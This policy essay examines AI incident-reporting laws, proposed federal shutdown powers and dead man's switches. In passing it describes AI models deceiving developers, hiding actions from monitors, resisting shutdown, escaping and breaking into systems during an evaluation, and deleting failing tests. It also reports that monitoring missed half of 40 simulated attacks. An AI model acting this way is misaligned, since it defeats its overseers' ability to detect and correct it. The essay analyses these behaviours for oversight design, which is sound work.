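Anthropic urged California to pass SB 53 and later supported the New York and Illinois laws. It had "mixed feelings" about the earlier bill, Amodei said in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, because precise tests written into law would be too rigid and soon out of date. Anthropic had little to lose from SB 53, since it already published much of what the law requires, but this experience also made it a fair judge of how much work the law would involve.

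Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called greater transparency "an important step" in a statement published by the advocacy group Encode. In the same release, Bruce Reed, a former White House deputy chief of staff, called SB 53 "a smart, targeted step forward". Clark Barrett, co-director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, called the bill "a positive step", according to the office of its author, Senator Scott Wiener. None of the three said it was enough. Two technology trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the July 2025 draft, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

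### Cost and secrecy

Reporting takes staff time, and Kolt and colleagues accept that some developers may lack the staff to collect and document the required information. Anthropic says SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety measures and spares smaller ones unnecessary burdens. Smaller companies still have some duties under the law, but the burden seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle. Training the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Wiener's office, and the leading developers were already publishing some of this information before any law required it.

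The government's costs look manageable too. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports and estimated that it would cost $10–25 million a year. Its forms would accept as much information as possible but require very little, so that companies would have fewer reasons not to file. A mandatory system would probably cost more, because somebody would have to check who had failed to report.

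Trade secrets are a more difficult problem. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that forcing it to reveal trade secrets violates the Fifth Amendment, which protects property (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's claims too general (AI Law Wiki, *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026*, 2026), so a company with more specific evidence might do better.

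Redaction and confidential filing answer most of this objection. An incident report can describe what a model did without describing how the company built it. A developer could tell a biosecurity agency about a dangerous biological capability without telling every other agency. But secrecy then depends on the recipient's security. Foreign intelligence services would badly want a government file on what the most dangerous models can do and which safeguards have failed. Sharing the reports with rivals and outside experts, as proposed in the 2024 scheme, would create more places to steal them from.

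### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and it protects companies too. How a court rules on a disclosure law depends heavily on which of three tests it applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes these tests.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law dictates what somebody must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. For commercial speech, courts may use the *Central Hudson* test, which requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and regulate no more than necessary. The most lenient test, *Zauderer*, applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. It requires that the disclosure be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly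 burdensome, and most disclosure laws survive it.

xAI's case is an early trial of these tests for AI. Judge Bernal treated the required summaries as commercial speech, because they help people decide whether to use one company's model or another's, as the ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explains. He then chose *Central Hudson* over the more lenient test, since the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising. He refused to block the law for now, but said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the refusal on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

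SB 53 looks more vulnerable than the law xAI is challenging, because an assessment of catastrophic risk is partly an opinion, whereas the source of a dataset is a fact. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law required them to "opine on" harmful content. In November 2026 the same court let California require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions but temporarily blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court also blocked the reporting of indirect emissions, so its distinction isn't simply between facts and opinions.

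The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends free speech, does not side with xAI. In July it filed a brief supporting relaxed review for laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

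The drawback of that advice is that a regulator also wants to know how dangerous a company thinks its model is. A law confined to facts could still require test scores and the date of a break-in, but it might have to leave out the company's judgement of what they mean. Incident reports are probably the safest part of SB 53, since they mostly record events and the company doesn't have to publish them.

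### Dangerous models below the threshold

Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 covered, or more so. SB 53 has the same weakness, and progress in training methods makes it worse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400% a year. If a capability needs a fifth as many operations each year, one that takes 10^26 operations now will take 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after. A new model with that capability would fall below the American threshold after one year and below the EU's after two.

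Ball adds that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. SB 53, however, does count later fine-tuning. Ball would instead regulate the company, including all its models and internal practices, because companies change more slowly than models. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets regulators consider other measures, such as test results or the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model below the threshold.

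Supporters of reporting can also accept the gap and still defend the threshold. Ball himself argues that watching the frontier gives the state a "preview" of abilities that many more people will soon have. If the largest models become dangerous first, the state can learn from reports about them what small models may do a year or two later. This doesn't help with specialised models that were never near the frontier, such as those trained on DNA sequences, for which Biden's order set a separate, much lower threshold.

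### Paperwork, and the test that nobody runs

A reporting duty can turn into a routine in which lawyers write vague documents and officials file them. The California committee found that the model cards developers publish at release vary widely in depth, so one model can look safer than another only because its developer wrote more. Kolt and colleagues propose approved auditors, penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and money for agencies to hire people who can understand the reports. The working group's supporters in the legislature also wanted companies to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a capability dangerous, so that outsiders could run the same tests and compare results.

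*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by three civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, to go further by combining prompt reporting of serious risks with outside audits. The auditors would have full access to a company's data and, through an API, to its models. They could discover a problem the company had left out of its report, which improving the reporting form would not reveal.

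But even an honest company can report only what it has found, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Suppose a company thinks a thorough test has a one-in-ten chance of finding something it would have to report, and that the report would cost it $100 million in delays and lawsuits. The reporting duty then gives the test an expected cost of $10 million, ten times California's maximum penalty for a single violation. The company may still run the test, because a customer or a criminal might otherwise find the danger first.

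The obvious remedy is to make the tests compulsory. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that even Biden's order didn't require companies to run particular evaluations or report particular capabilities. She recommends that a hypothetical government AI project specify both. Staff would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The reporting threshold would be well below the level considered dangerous, so filing a report would be routine and not an admission of fault.

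This remedy is awkward for people who chose reporting because nobody yet knew which tests to require. Amodei objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that prescribed tests would soon be out of date. A law could let an agency update the tests, but the agency would then need the expertise and rule-making power that a light reporting law was supposed to avoid. This is the strongest objection to relying on reporting alone.

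### Whether a report should count as evidence

Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the developer discovers that its staff had ignored an earlier warning. If the hospital can use the incident report in court, the company's lawyers will want to remove the sentence about the warning, which is probably the one other developers most need to read. If the law instead protects the company from liability for anything it reports, the sentence will stay in, but the hospital may get no compensation and the company will have less reason to heed the next warning.

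Kolt and colleagues favour safe harbours, which protect a company from liability arising from its participation in the scheme, and cite similar rules in environmental and financial regulation. They would also penalise false reports. How much accountability is lost depends on what the safe harbour covers. A narrow one could keep the report itself out of court while leaving the hospital free to demand the company's logs and question its staff. The company could still be held liable for the incident, but describing it honestly would add less to that risk. The narrow version seems better, because a company should not be able to avoid a lawsuit just by filing a report.

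It also matters who receives the reports. Croxton and colleagues wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to run their hub because it sets standards and doesn't punish anyone, much as NASA collects confidential reports for the US aviation regulator. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue over a breach. The final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services. In Illinois they will go to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, so companies there will know that an official who receives their reports may sue them.

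### A report stops nothing by itself

Supporters of reporting mostly concede this. The working group called transparency valuable but "not sufficient", partly because developers don't fully understand their own models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the law a good first step but points out that it wouldn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already in use. The law also has no mechanism for an emergency response.

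Amodei has changed his position too. He now writes that the risks are "clearly here" and that it is "time to go beyond transparency". He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Companies would still have to report incidents promptly, but officials could also act on them.

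## The case for joining reports to a power to order a shutdown

Suppose an official in California's Office of Emergency Services reads an incident report about a model that has been deceiving its developer and hiding its work from the company's monitors. Under SB 53, she can call the company and forward the report to legislators, but she cannot order the company to stop the model. If the company thinks the danger is small, or fears losing customers to rivals during a pause, it can keep the model running.

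The basic argument for letting a public authority order a shutdown is that a developer is likely to stop a model too late, even if its reports are honest. The developer loses all the revenue from a model it stops, whereas other people would suffer most of the harm if the model stayed on. Audits and disclosures can reveal that a company has broken its obligations, but "detection without a defined consequence does not bind", as Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The paper, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, is a critique of OpenAI's policy proposals.

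An official who can order a shutdown also needs reports, because someone who knew only what a company had published would have to guess when to use that power. The European Commission can already demand information about a model and restrict or recall it within the European market. Three House bills from the summer of 2026 would move the United States toward having both powers. One covers only reports, but those could supply the evidence for an order under either of the others.

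### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the reporting bill, H.R. 9477. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and would cover those models. Because it has no computing threshold, it could cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but nobody would have to report until the department finished its list.

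The bill would require a developer to report any listed incident within seven days of when it knew, or reasonably believed, that the incident had happened. The list is much longer than the state laws' definitions of a critical safety incident. It includes a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems. It also includes the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt, and attempted thefts with a credible prospect of success.

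Dangerous capabilities are also on the list, whether or not anyone has used them. A company would have to report that its model could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also have to report a model that showed, "when unprompted", that it could greatly speed up AI research in ways that might have serious implications for national security or public safety. The word "unprompted" narrows that duty a good deal, because developers normally ask their models to do research.

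The bill goes further than the state laws on near misses. A developer would have to report when a serious harm was reasonably likely to occur and only luck prevented it. For example, a model might give working instructions for growing a pathogen to a customer who turns out to be a novelist with no intention of using them. The company would have to report this because its safeguards failed and only the customer's good intentions prevented the harm. If a filter had blocked the instructions, the near-miss rule would not apply. Petrov's false alarm in 1983 might not have qualified either, since his job was to check the satellites' warnings, so he was arguably one of the safeguards.

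If a report showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to inform the four party leaders in Congress and the chairs of six committees. It would have 30 days to inform them of supplemental reports. The text sets no deadline for telling them about other first reports.

Moran's bill also limits how anyone could use a report against the developer that filed it. Courts could not admit the report as evidence against the developer, and opponents could not demand it in a lawsuit. A victim could still sue on evidence obtained independently, such as the developer's logs, so this part of the bill is close to a narrow safe harbour. The ban on regulatory use is broader. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate or punish the developer.

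That ban has two exceptions. Agencies could use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself, or to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The second exception would be vital if Congress also created a shutdown power. Without it, a company could argue that the government had unlawfully used the company's own report to shut down its model.

The Commerce Department could issue subpoenas, demand missing records and impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day a violation continued. But the bill gives it no express power to restrict a model, so the department might learn within a week that a model was resisting shutdown but have to rely on persuasion or another law to restrict it.

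### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security issue shutdown orders through the head of its cybersecurity agency.

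The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. If a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second rented for $2 an hour, $100 million would buy about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, a little above California's threshold. If the rent halved, the same money would buy twice as many operations, so the bill's threshold would rise as chips became cheaper unless the department changed the definition in its annual update. To be covered, a company must also offer such a system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with few customers would be exempt, as would a company that kept its only frontier model for internal use.

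Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system's output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down entirely. Under the text, the department would only have to consider requiring throttling, although Politico described it as a requirement. The department would also have to consider a graduated scale of responses, which might range from slowing a model or disabling one capability to a full shutdown. It would have to consider moving customers to an earlier version, and the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

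The department could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One type is unintended behaviour by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The other types, which require no injury, include interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding a capability or action from a monitoring mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

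That last definition is very broad. A coding agent that deleted a failing test so that its program appeared to work would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. But the bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident, so the department could hardly shut down a model used by millions because of one deleted test. The definition also excludes structured testing, so it might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which happened during an evaluation.

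The power is narrow in one respect, because the department could act only after an incident had occurred and not on a forecast, however alarming. A test result showing that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon would not be enough, and neither would a human intruder's theft of the weights.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and logs, and warn its users. It would have 48 hours to petition the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during that process. If the department didn't answer within five days, the petition would be treated as denied. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The order would have no expiry date, so it could outlast the danger unless the department or a court ended it.

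The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident. This is slow for a law about emergencies, especially since the department needs to know about an incident before it can order anything. The department could act sooner if it learned of the incident from a victim, an intelligence agency or the press.

After ordering a shutdown, the department would use audits, remote data or inspections to verify that the company had obeyed. The bill doesn't expressly require anyone to test the switch before an emergency. In September, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most AI companies had ways to turn off their systems, but asked whether the law should require a kill switch and whether it should be "verifiable by a third party" (Constantin, 2026, *AI kill switches may need to be mandatory*).

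### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most elaborate of the three bills on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would put reports, outside inspection and emergency orders in one department, Commerce. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would do most of the work.

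A company's duties would depend on its size, and each tier would also owe everything the tiers below it owed:

| Tier | Test, with money counted over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Incident reports; a public report with each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, annual audit, registration, summaries of internal-use risk |
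| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That seems a mistake, because better training methods are quickly giving dangerous capabilities to models that fall below any fixed threshold.

All three tiers would have New York's deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident: 72 hours normally, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if lives are in imminent danger. The definition of an incident closes the largest gap in the state laws by including the theft of weights and the loss of control of a model even if nobody has been hurt, but it doesn't define loss of control. Penalties for failing to report could reach $1 million a day. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue over violations themselves.

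Very large developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by the department. Unlike an Illinois auditor, a verifier would judge whether the company's framework was good enough. It would have access to unredacted documents, staff and systems, and would look at models used internally as well as those on sale. It would report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months.

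A model is "good enough" if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. On a simple reading, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion of damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, so a model with that risk would pass if its expected benefits were worth more. Verifiers would have to estimate a model's economic value as well as its dangers, which is an unusual task for a safety inspector. They would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to meet the standard.

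A verifier that found a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible emergency order. This is the clearest link between reporting and shutdown in any of the bills. The link is weaker for a developer's own incident reports. The Under Secretary must review each report, but the bill sets no deadline for the review and does not require anyone to consider an order afterwards.

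### How a section 8 order would work

Section 8 would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This includes training runs and unreleased models. An order could stop all of these activities or only one use, such as access by a particular group of customers, and it would normally extend to modified copies of the model and to new models trained largely on its output. The Secretary could act before an incident, but only if the risk were very grave. Like SB 53, the bill sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage.

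The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A company that received the order on 1 March 2027 would have until 11 March to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. If the company asked on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April.

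The provisional order would lapse after 45 days, on 15 April. To keep the model off, the Secretary would have to issue a final order by then, with written findings. A final order issued on 15 April would lapse after 90 days, on 14 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only after making a new finding based on current facts. If the Secretary did nothing, the company could switch the model back on, whereas a permission that had to be renewed would lapse.

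A court could not review the provisional order until a final one was issued, except to hear a claim that the law was unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose the use of its main product for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. But the bill requires the Secretary to give reasons, notify Congress within three days and lift the order once the risk has passed.

Penalties for disobeying an order could reach $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could face up to ten years in prison. The prison term may matter more than the fines to the biggest companies. For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, even the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty of $20 million a day would be about 15% of its daily turnover of roughly $137 million.

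### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. The sponsors' explanation, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, so "new" apparently doesn't exempt laws already in force. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

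The draft that the FRONTIER Act came from would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Act's own clause displacing state laws has no end date. It also has no delayed start date, so those laws could lose their force as soon as the president signed the bill. The department would then have 180 days to set up its system for receiving incident reports, and companies would have a year to publish frameworks. For up to six months, a company might have no working channel for a report that California had required until the signing. Delaying the clause until the federal system was running would solve this.

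### The three bills compared

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that Commerce designates | Companies earning $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing power | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers |
| Deadline for a report | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | 15 days | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent risk to life |
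| Who receives it | Commerce | Homeland Security | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Theft of weights by an outsider, nobody hurt | Reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Near misses | Reportable if only luck prevented serious harm | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| Power to stop a model | None | After a covered incident | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
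| Length of an order | – | No expiry date | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $2 million a day | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | – | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; up to ten years in prison |
| State laws on frontier AI | Stay in force | Stay in force | Mostly displaced |

The shutdown powers would work differently if a model in use by customers hid its actions from its developer's monitors and nobody had been hurt. Homeland Security could order a restriction immediately, because concealment is a covered incident. Commerce could not act under the FRONTIER Act unless it also found an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

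In the other case, a developer's tests show that a finished model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and the company plans to release it the next morning with weak safeguards. Homeland Security would have no power to act, because no covered incident has occurred. Commerce could issue a provisional order that night if it judged the risk imminent and someone had told it about the tests. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the company to report the capability, but would by default give it a week to do so. The two shutdown bills therefore complement each other. However, the FRONTIER Act as written would make them difficult to combine, because its section 8 would be the only lawful way for any federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section.

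### OpenAI's blueprint

Some of the companies that these bills would regulate have proposed federal laws of their own. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes a law that would build on the three state laws and then displace them. Companies would publish frameworks, hire outside auditors and report critical safety incidents, though only those "involving deployed models". Before release, the most capable models would also have to undergo testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

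CAISI could recommend precautions but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that a new institution should take on responsibilities gradually and that no single body should be the gatekeeper.

Khan objects that a required test with no power to stop a release is close to advice. She argues that publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for ordinary risks, but neither can undo a catastrophe. She objects more strongly to the rule that permits a release automatically if CAISI misses its deadline, because it makes the system weakest when CAISI is busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead. She accepts that keeping a single government censor away from new models is a legitimate aim.

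Her other criticisms apply to the House bills too. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself, so a duty to report either may be hard to enforce. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. She also warns against displacing the state laws before a federal replacement works. Since there are only about five frontier developers, she asks why the government shouldn't assess them itself instead of building a new industry of private assessors. The same question applies to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers.

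### Anthropic's conditions for blocking a model

In his essay, Amodei called for a government power to block a release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published eight days after OpenAI's plan, works out how a government might use that power. The framework would cover companies that train models using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

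The framework offers several options. In the main one, a government agency could act in four situations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required risk reports or outside evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The company's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

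The agency could then seek fines or stop the company from deploying further models until it had fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also suggests ways to prevent abuse of this power. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, with temporary measures available in an emergency. Another option would let the agency act only on the four conditions, not on its own view of a model's risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. But if the company and its evaluator both missed a danger that the agency's experts had noticed, the agency could do nothing.

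Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Six weeks later, the FRONTIER Act went further in one respect. It would let officials stop development and internal use, while Anthropic's remedies concern deployment. The bill would also require incident reports much sooner than the 15 days Anthropic proposes. Anthropic would accept a federal system that displaces state laws only if that system were at least as strong as the toughest measures in its framework.

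### The voluntary federal framework

The federal government's current approach is based on an executive order that President Trump signed in early June 2026. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Amodei's proposal would go further by making testing compulsory.

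On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published its plan, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

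These events strengthen the case for a shutdown power with written rules. The government evidently can force a company to withdraw a model, but export-control law was not designed for that. Under the FRONTIER Act, even the president would have to use section 8, with its findings, hearings and time limits, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might avoid those limits by giving a different reason, such as espionage, and the courts would then have to decide what its real reason was.

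### The bills at the end of this Congress

None of the three bills is law, and any that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and a second committee is responsible for part of it. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

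The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to turn the relevant part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft, into a bill. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes that as fast for Congress on any subject. The July break-in added urgency. One sponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Another, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models and pressed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

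The larger draft had also drawn opposition from the House Democratic Commission on AI within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. State bills so far suggest that reporting duties will be easier to pass than shutdown powers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law.

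## The case for a safeguard that acts unless people renew it

Under both House bills that would create a shutdown power, an official has to learn of a danger, judge how serious it is and sign an order. Each step takes time and can fail. A dead man's switch would stop the system without these steps.

The main attraction is that nobody has to recognise the danger first. AI companies' monitors still miss a great deal. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its automated monitoring ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them, so a tripwire connected to it would have missed those 20. Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its system adds roughly 20% to the computing power of the work it watches, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI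 Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A timer costs almost nothing to run, though a false trip can be expensive.

A dead man's switch also covers cases in which the people who ought to act can't. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) discusses two older worries about kill switches for superintelligent AI. Elon Musk had pointed out that the AI could kill the people authorized to use the switch, and the researcher Hugo de Garis had pointed out that bribed humans might sabotage it. In response, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy proposed a dead man's switch that would fire if no humans were left or if anyone tampered with the kill switch. The same reasoning applies when the people responsible simply can't be reached, such as when two engineers stop answering at two in the morning.

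The switch also moves the burden of acting onto whoever wants to continue. Suppose a safety manager thinks a training run should pause and her chief executive disagrees. If the company has only a kill switch, she has to defy him to use it. If the run needs her signature every week, she only has to withhold it, and he has to find another signatory or change the rule to continue. He may well do that, but there will be a record that he continued without her approval.

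The argument is weaker when a model deceives the people in charge. Engineers who see nothing wrong will reset the timer, so a simple timer would probably have let through the same 20 attacks that Anthropic's monitoring never caught. A dead man's switch still protects against silence and refusal, but it helps against deception only if renewal depends on evidence the model can't easily fake.

### A timer in the data centre

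A company could build the operational version itself. For a training run that lasts three months, it might work like this:

1. The company chooses what the switch will cut off: electrical power, permission to compute, or users' access.
2. It installs a timer that controls that resource, in a place that neither the model nor the cluster's ordinary software can reach.
3. The timer counts down from the renewal interval, say six hours.
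4. Before it reaches zero, a named engineer checks the run and resets the timer.
5. If nobody does, the cluster saves its progress and the timer cuts the resource off.
6. The run stays off until staff have found out why nobody renewed it.

In the first step, a power cut would be the hardest for software to get round, but it would also stop the logging that might explain what had happened. If the timer instead withdraws permission to compute, the machines stay on but do not run the model, so staff can still inspect them. Cutting off users protects the public from a faulty product but does nothing about a model that is misbehaving inside the company. The forum post on dead-switches lists all three targets, favours hardware over software, and suggests using several layers.

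Some existing products come close to this kind of safeguard. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs, such as passwords and access keys, but an operator has to trigger it. In a dead man's version, the credentials would expire every hour, and the agent would lose its access once people stopped issuing new ones.

Permission that expires has an engineering advantage over an order to stop. An order works only if it reaches the machine and the machine carries it out, so a cut cable or a software bug can leave the model running. If the machine needs fresh permission to continue, a cut cable stops it when the current permission expires.

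### A permission that runs out

A timer that the company controls won't stop a company determined to continue. The legal version gives someone else control over renewal. A law would permit a developer to train or deploy a model for a fixed term, and the permission would lapse unless the developer met the conditions for renewal.

Suppose the permission runs until 30 June 2027. By 31 May the company has to file a report on the model's risks and any incidents since the last renewal. If it files nothing, it must stop using the model at the end of June, and each day of use after that is a violation. An official only has to prove that the company didn't file the report, not that the model is dangerous.

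The law could instead require an audit or a new approval. If it requires only a report, the model stops only when the company fails to file. With an audit, the model also stops if the auditor refuses to sign or can't finish in time. If a regulator has to approve each renewal, an overworked office could shut down a safe model by failing to reply. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law does the opposite and lets a developer release a model when the government's testers miss their deadline. The limited extension that Khan suggested in reply would also work for renewals. If the company had filed on time and the regulator was late, the permission might run for another 30 days, to 30 July, and then lapse.

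A stricter condition protects better against a company that files a false report on time. An audit seems the best of these conditions for most renewals because someone other than the developer reviews the evidence, and a company can find a second auditor more easily than a second regulator.

A lapsed permission doesn't switch off a machine by itself, so the two versions could be combined by having the regulator or auditor supply a code that resets the timer. Some proposals would build that check into the chips.

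### The forum post and its critics

The forum post makes the most direct case for using these switches on AI. Its main example is a locked hardware switch on a model in training. The switch shuts down nearly all processing and memory unless somebody resets it within a week. If nobody does, the people with access are either unable or unwilling to, and both are good reasons to stop. An AI that seized control of its cluster would lose it within a week unless it could reset the switch.

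The author also thinks developers would accept such a switch fairly easily, because those who trust their models don't expect it to fire and can reset it if it fires by mistake. This probably underrates how much companies dislike interruptions, but a company confident in its staff and its model does give up little by agreeing.

The post's governance proposal starts from the same idea. The author argues that leading AI companies would refuse to halt work every year for a government audit, but might agree now to all be audited within a month if any of them had a major incident from an approved list. The company that had the incident would stop operating until its audit was complete. In a milder version, only that company would be audited.

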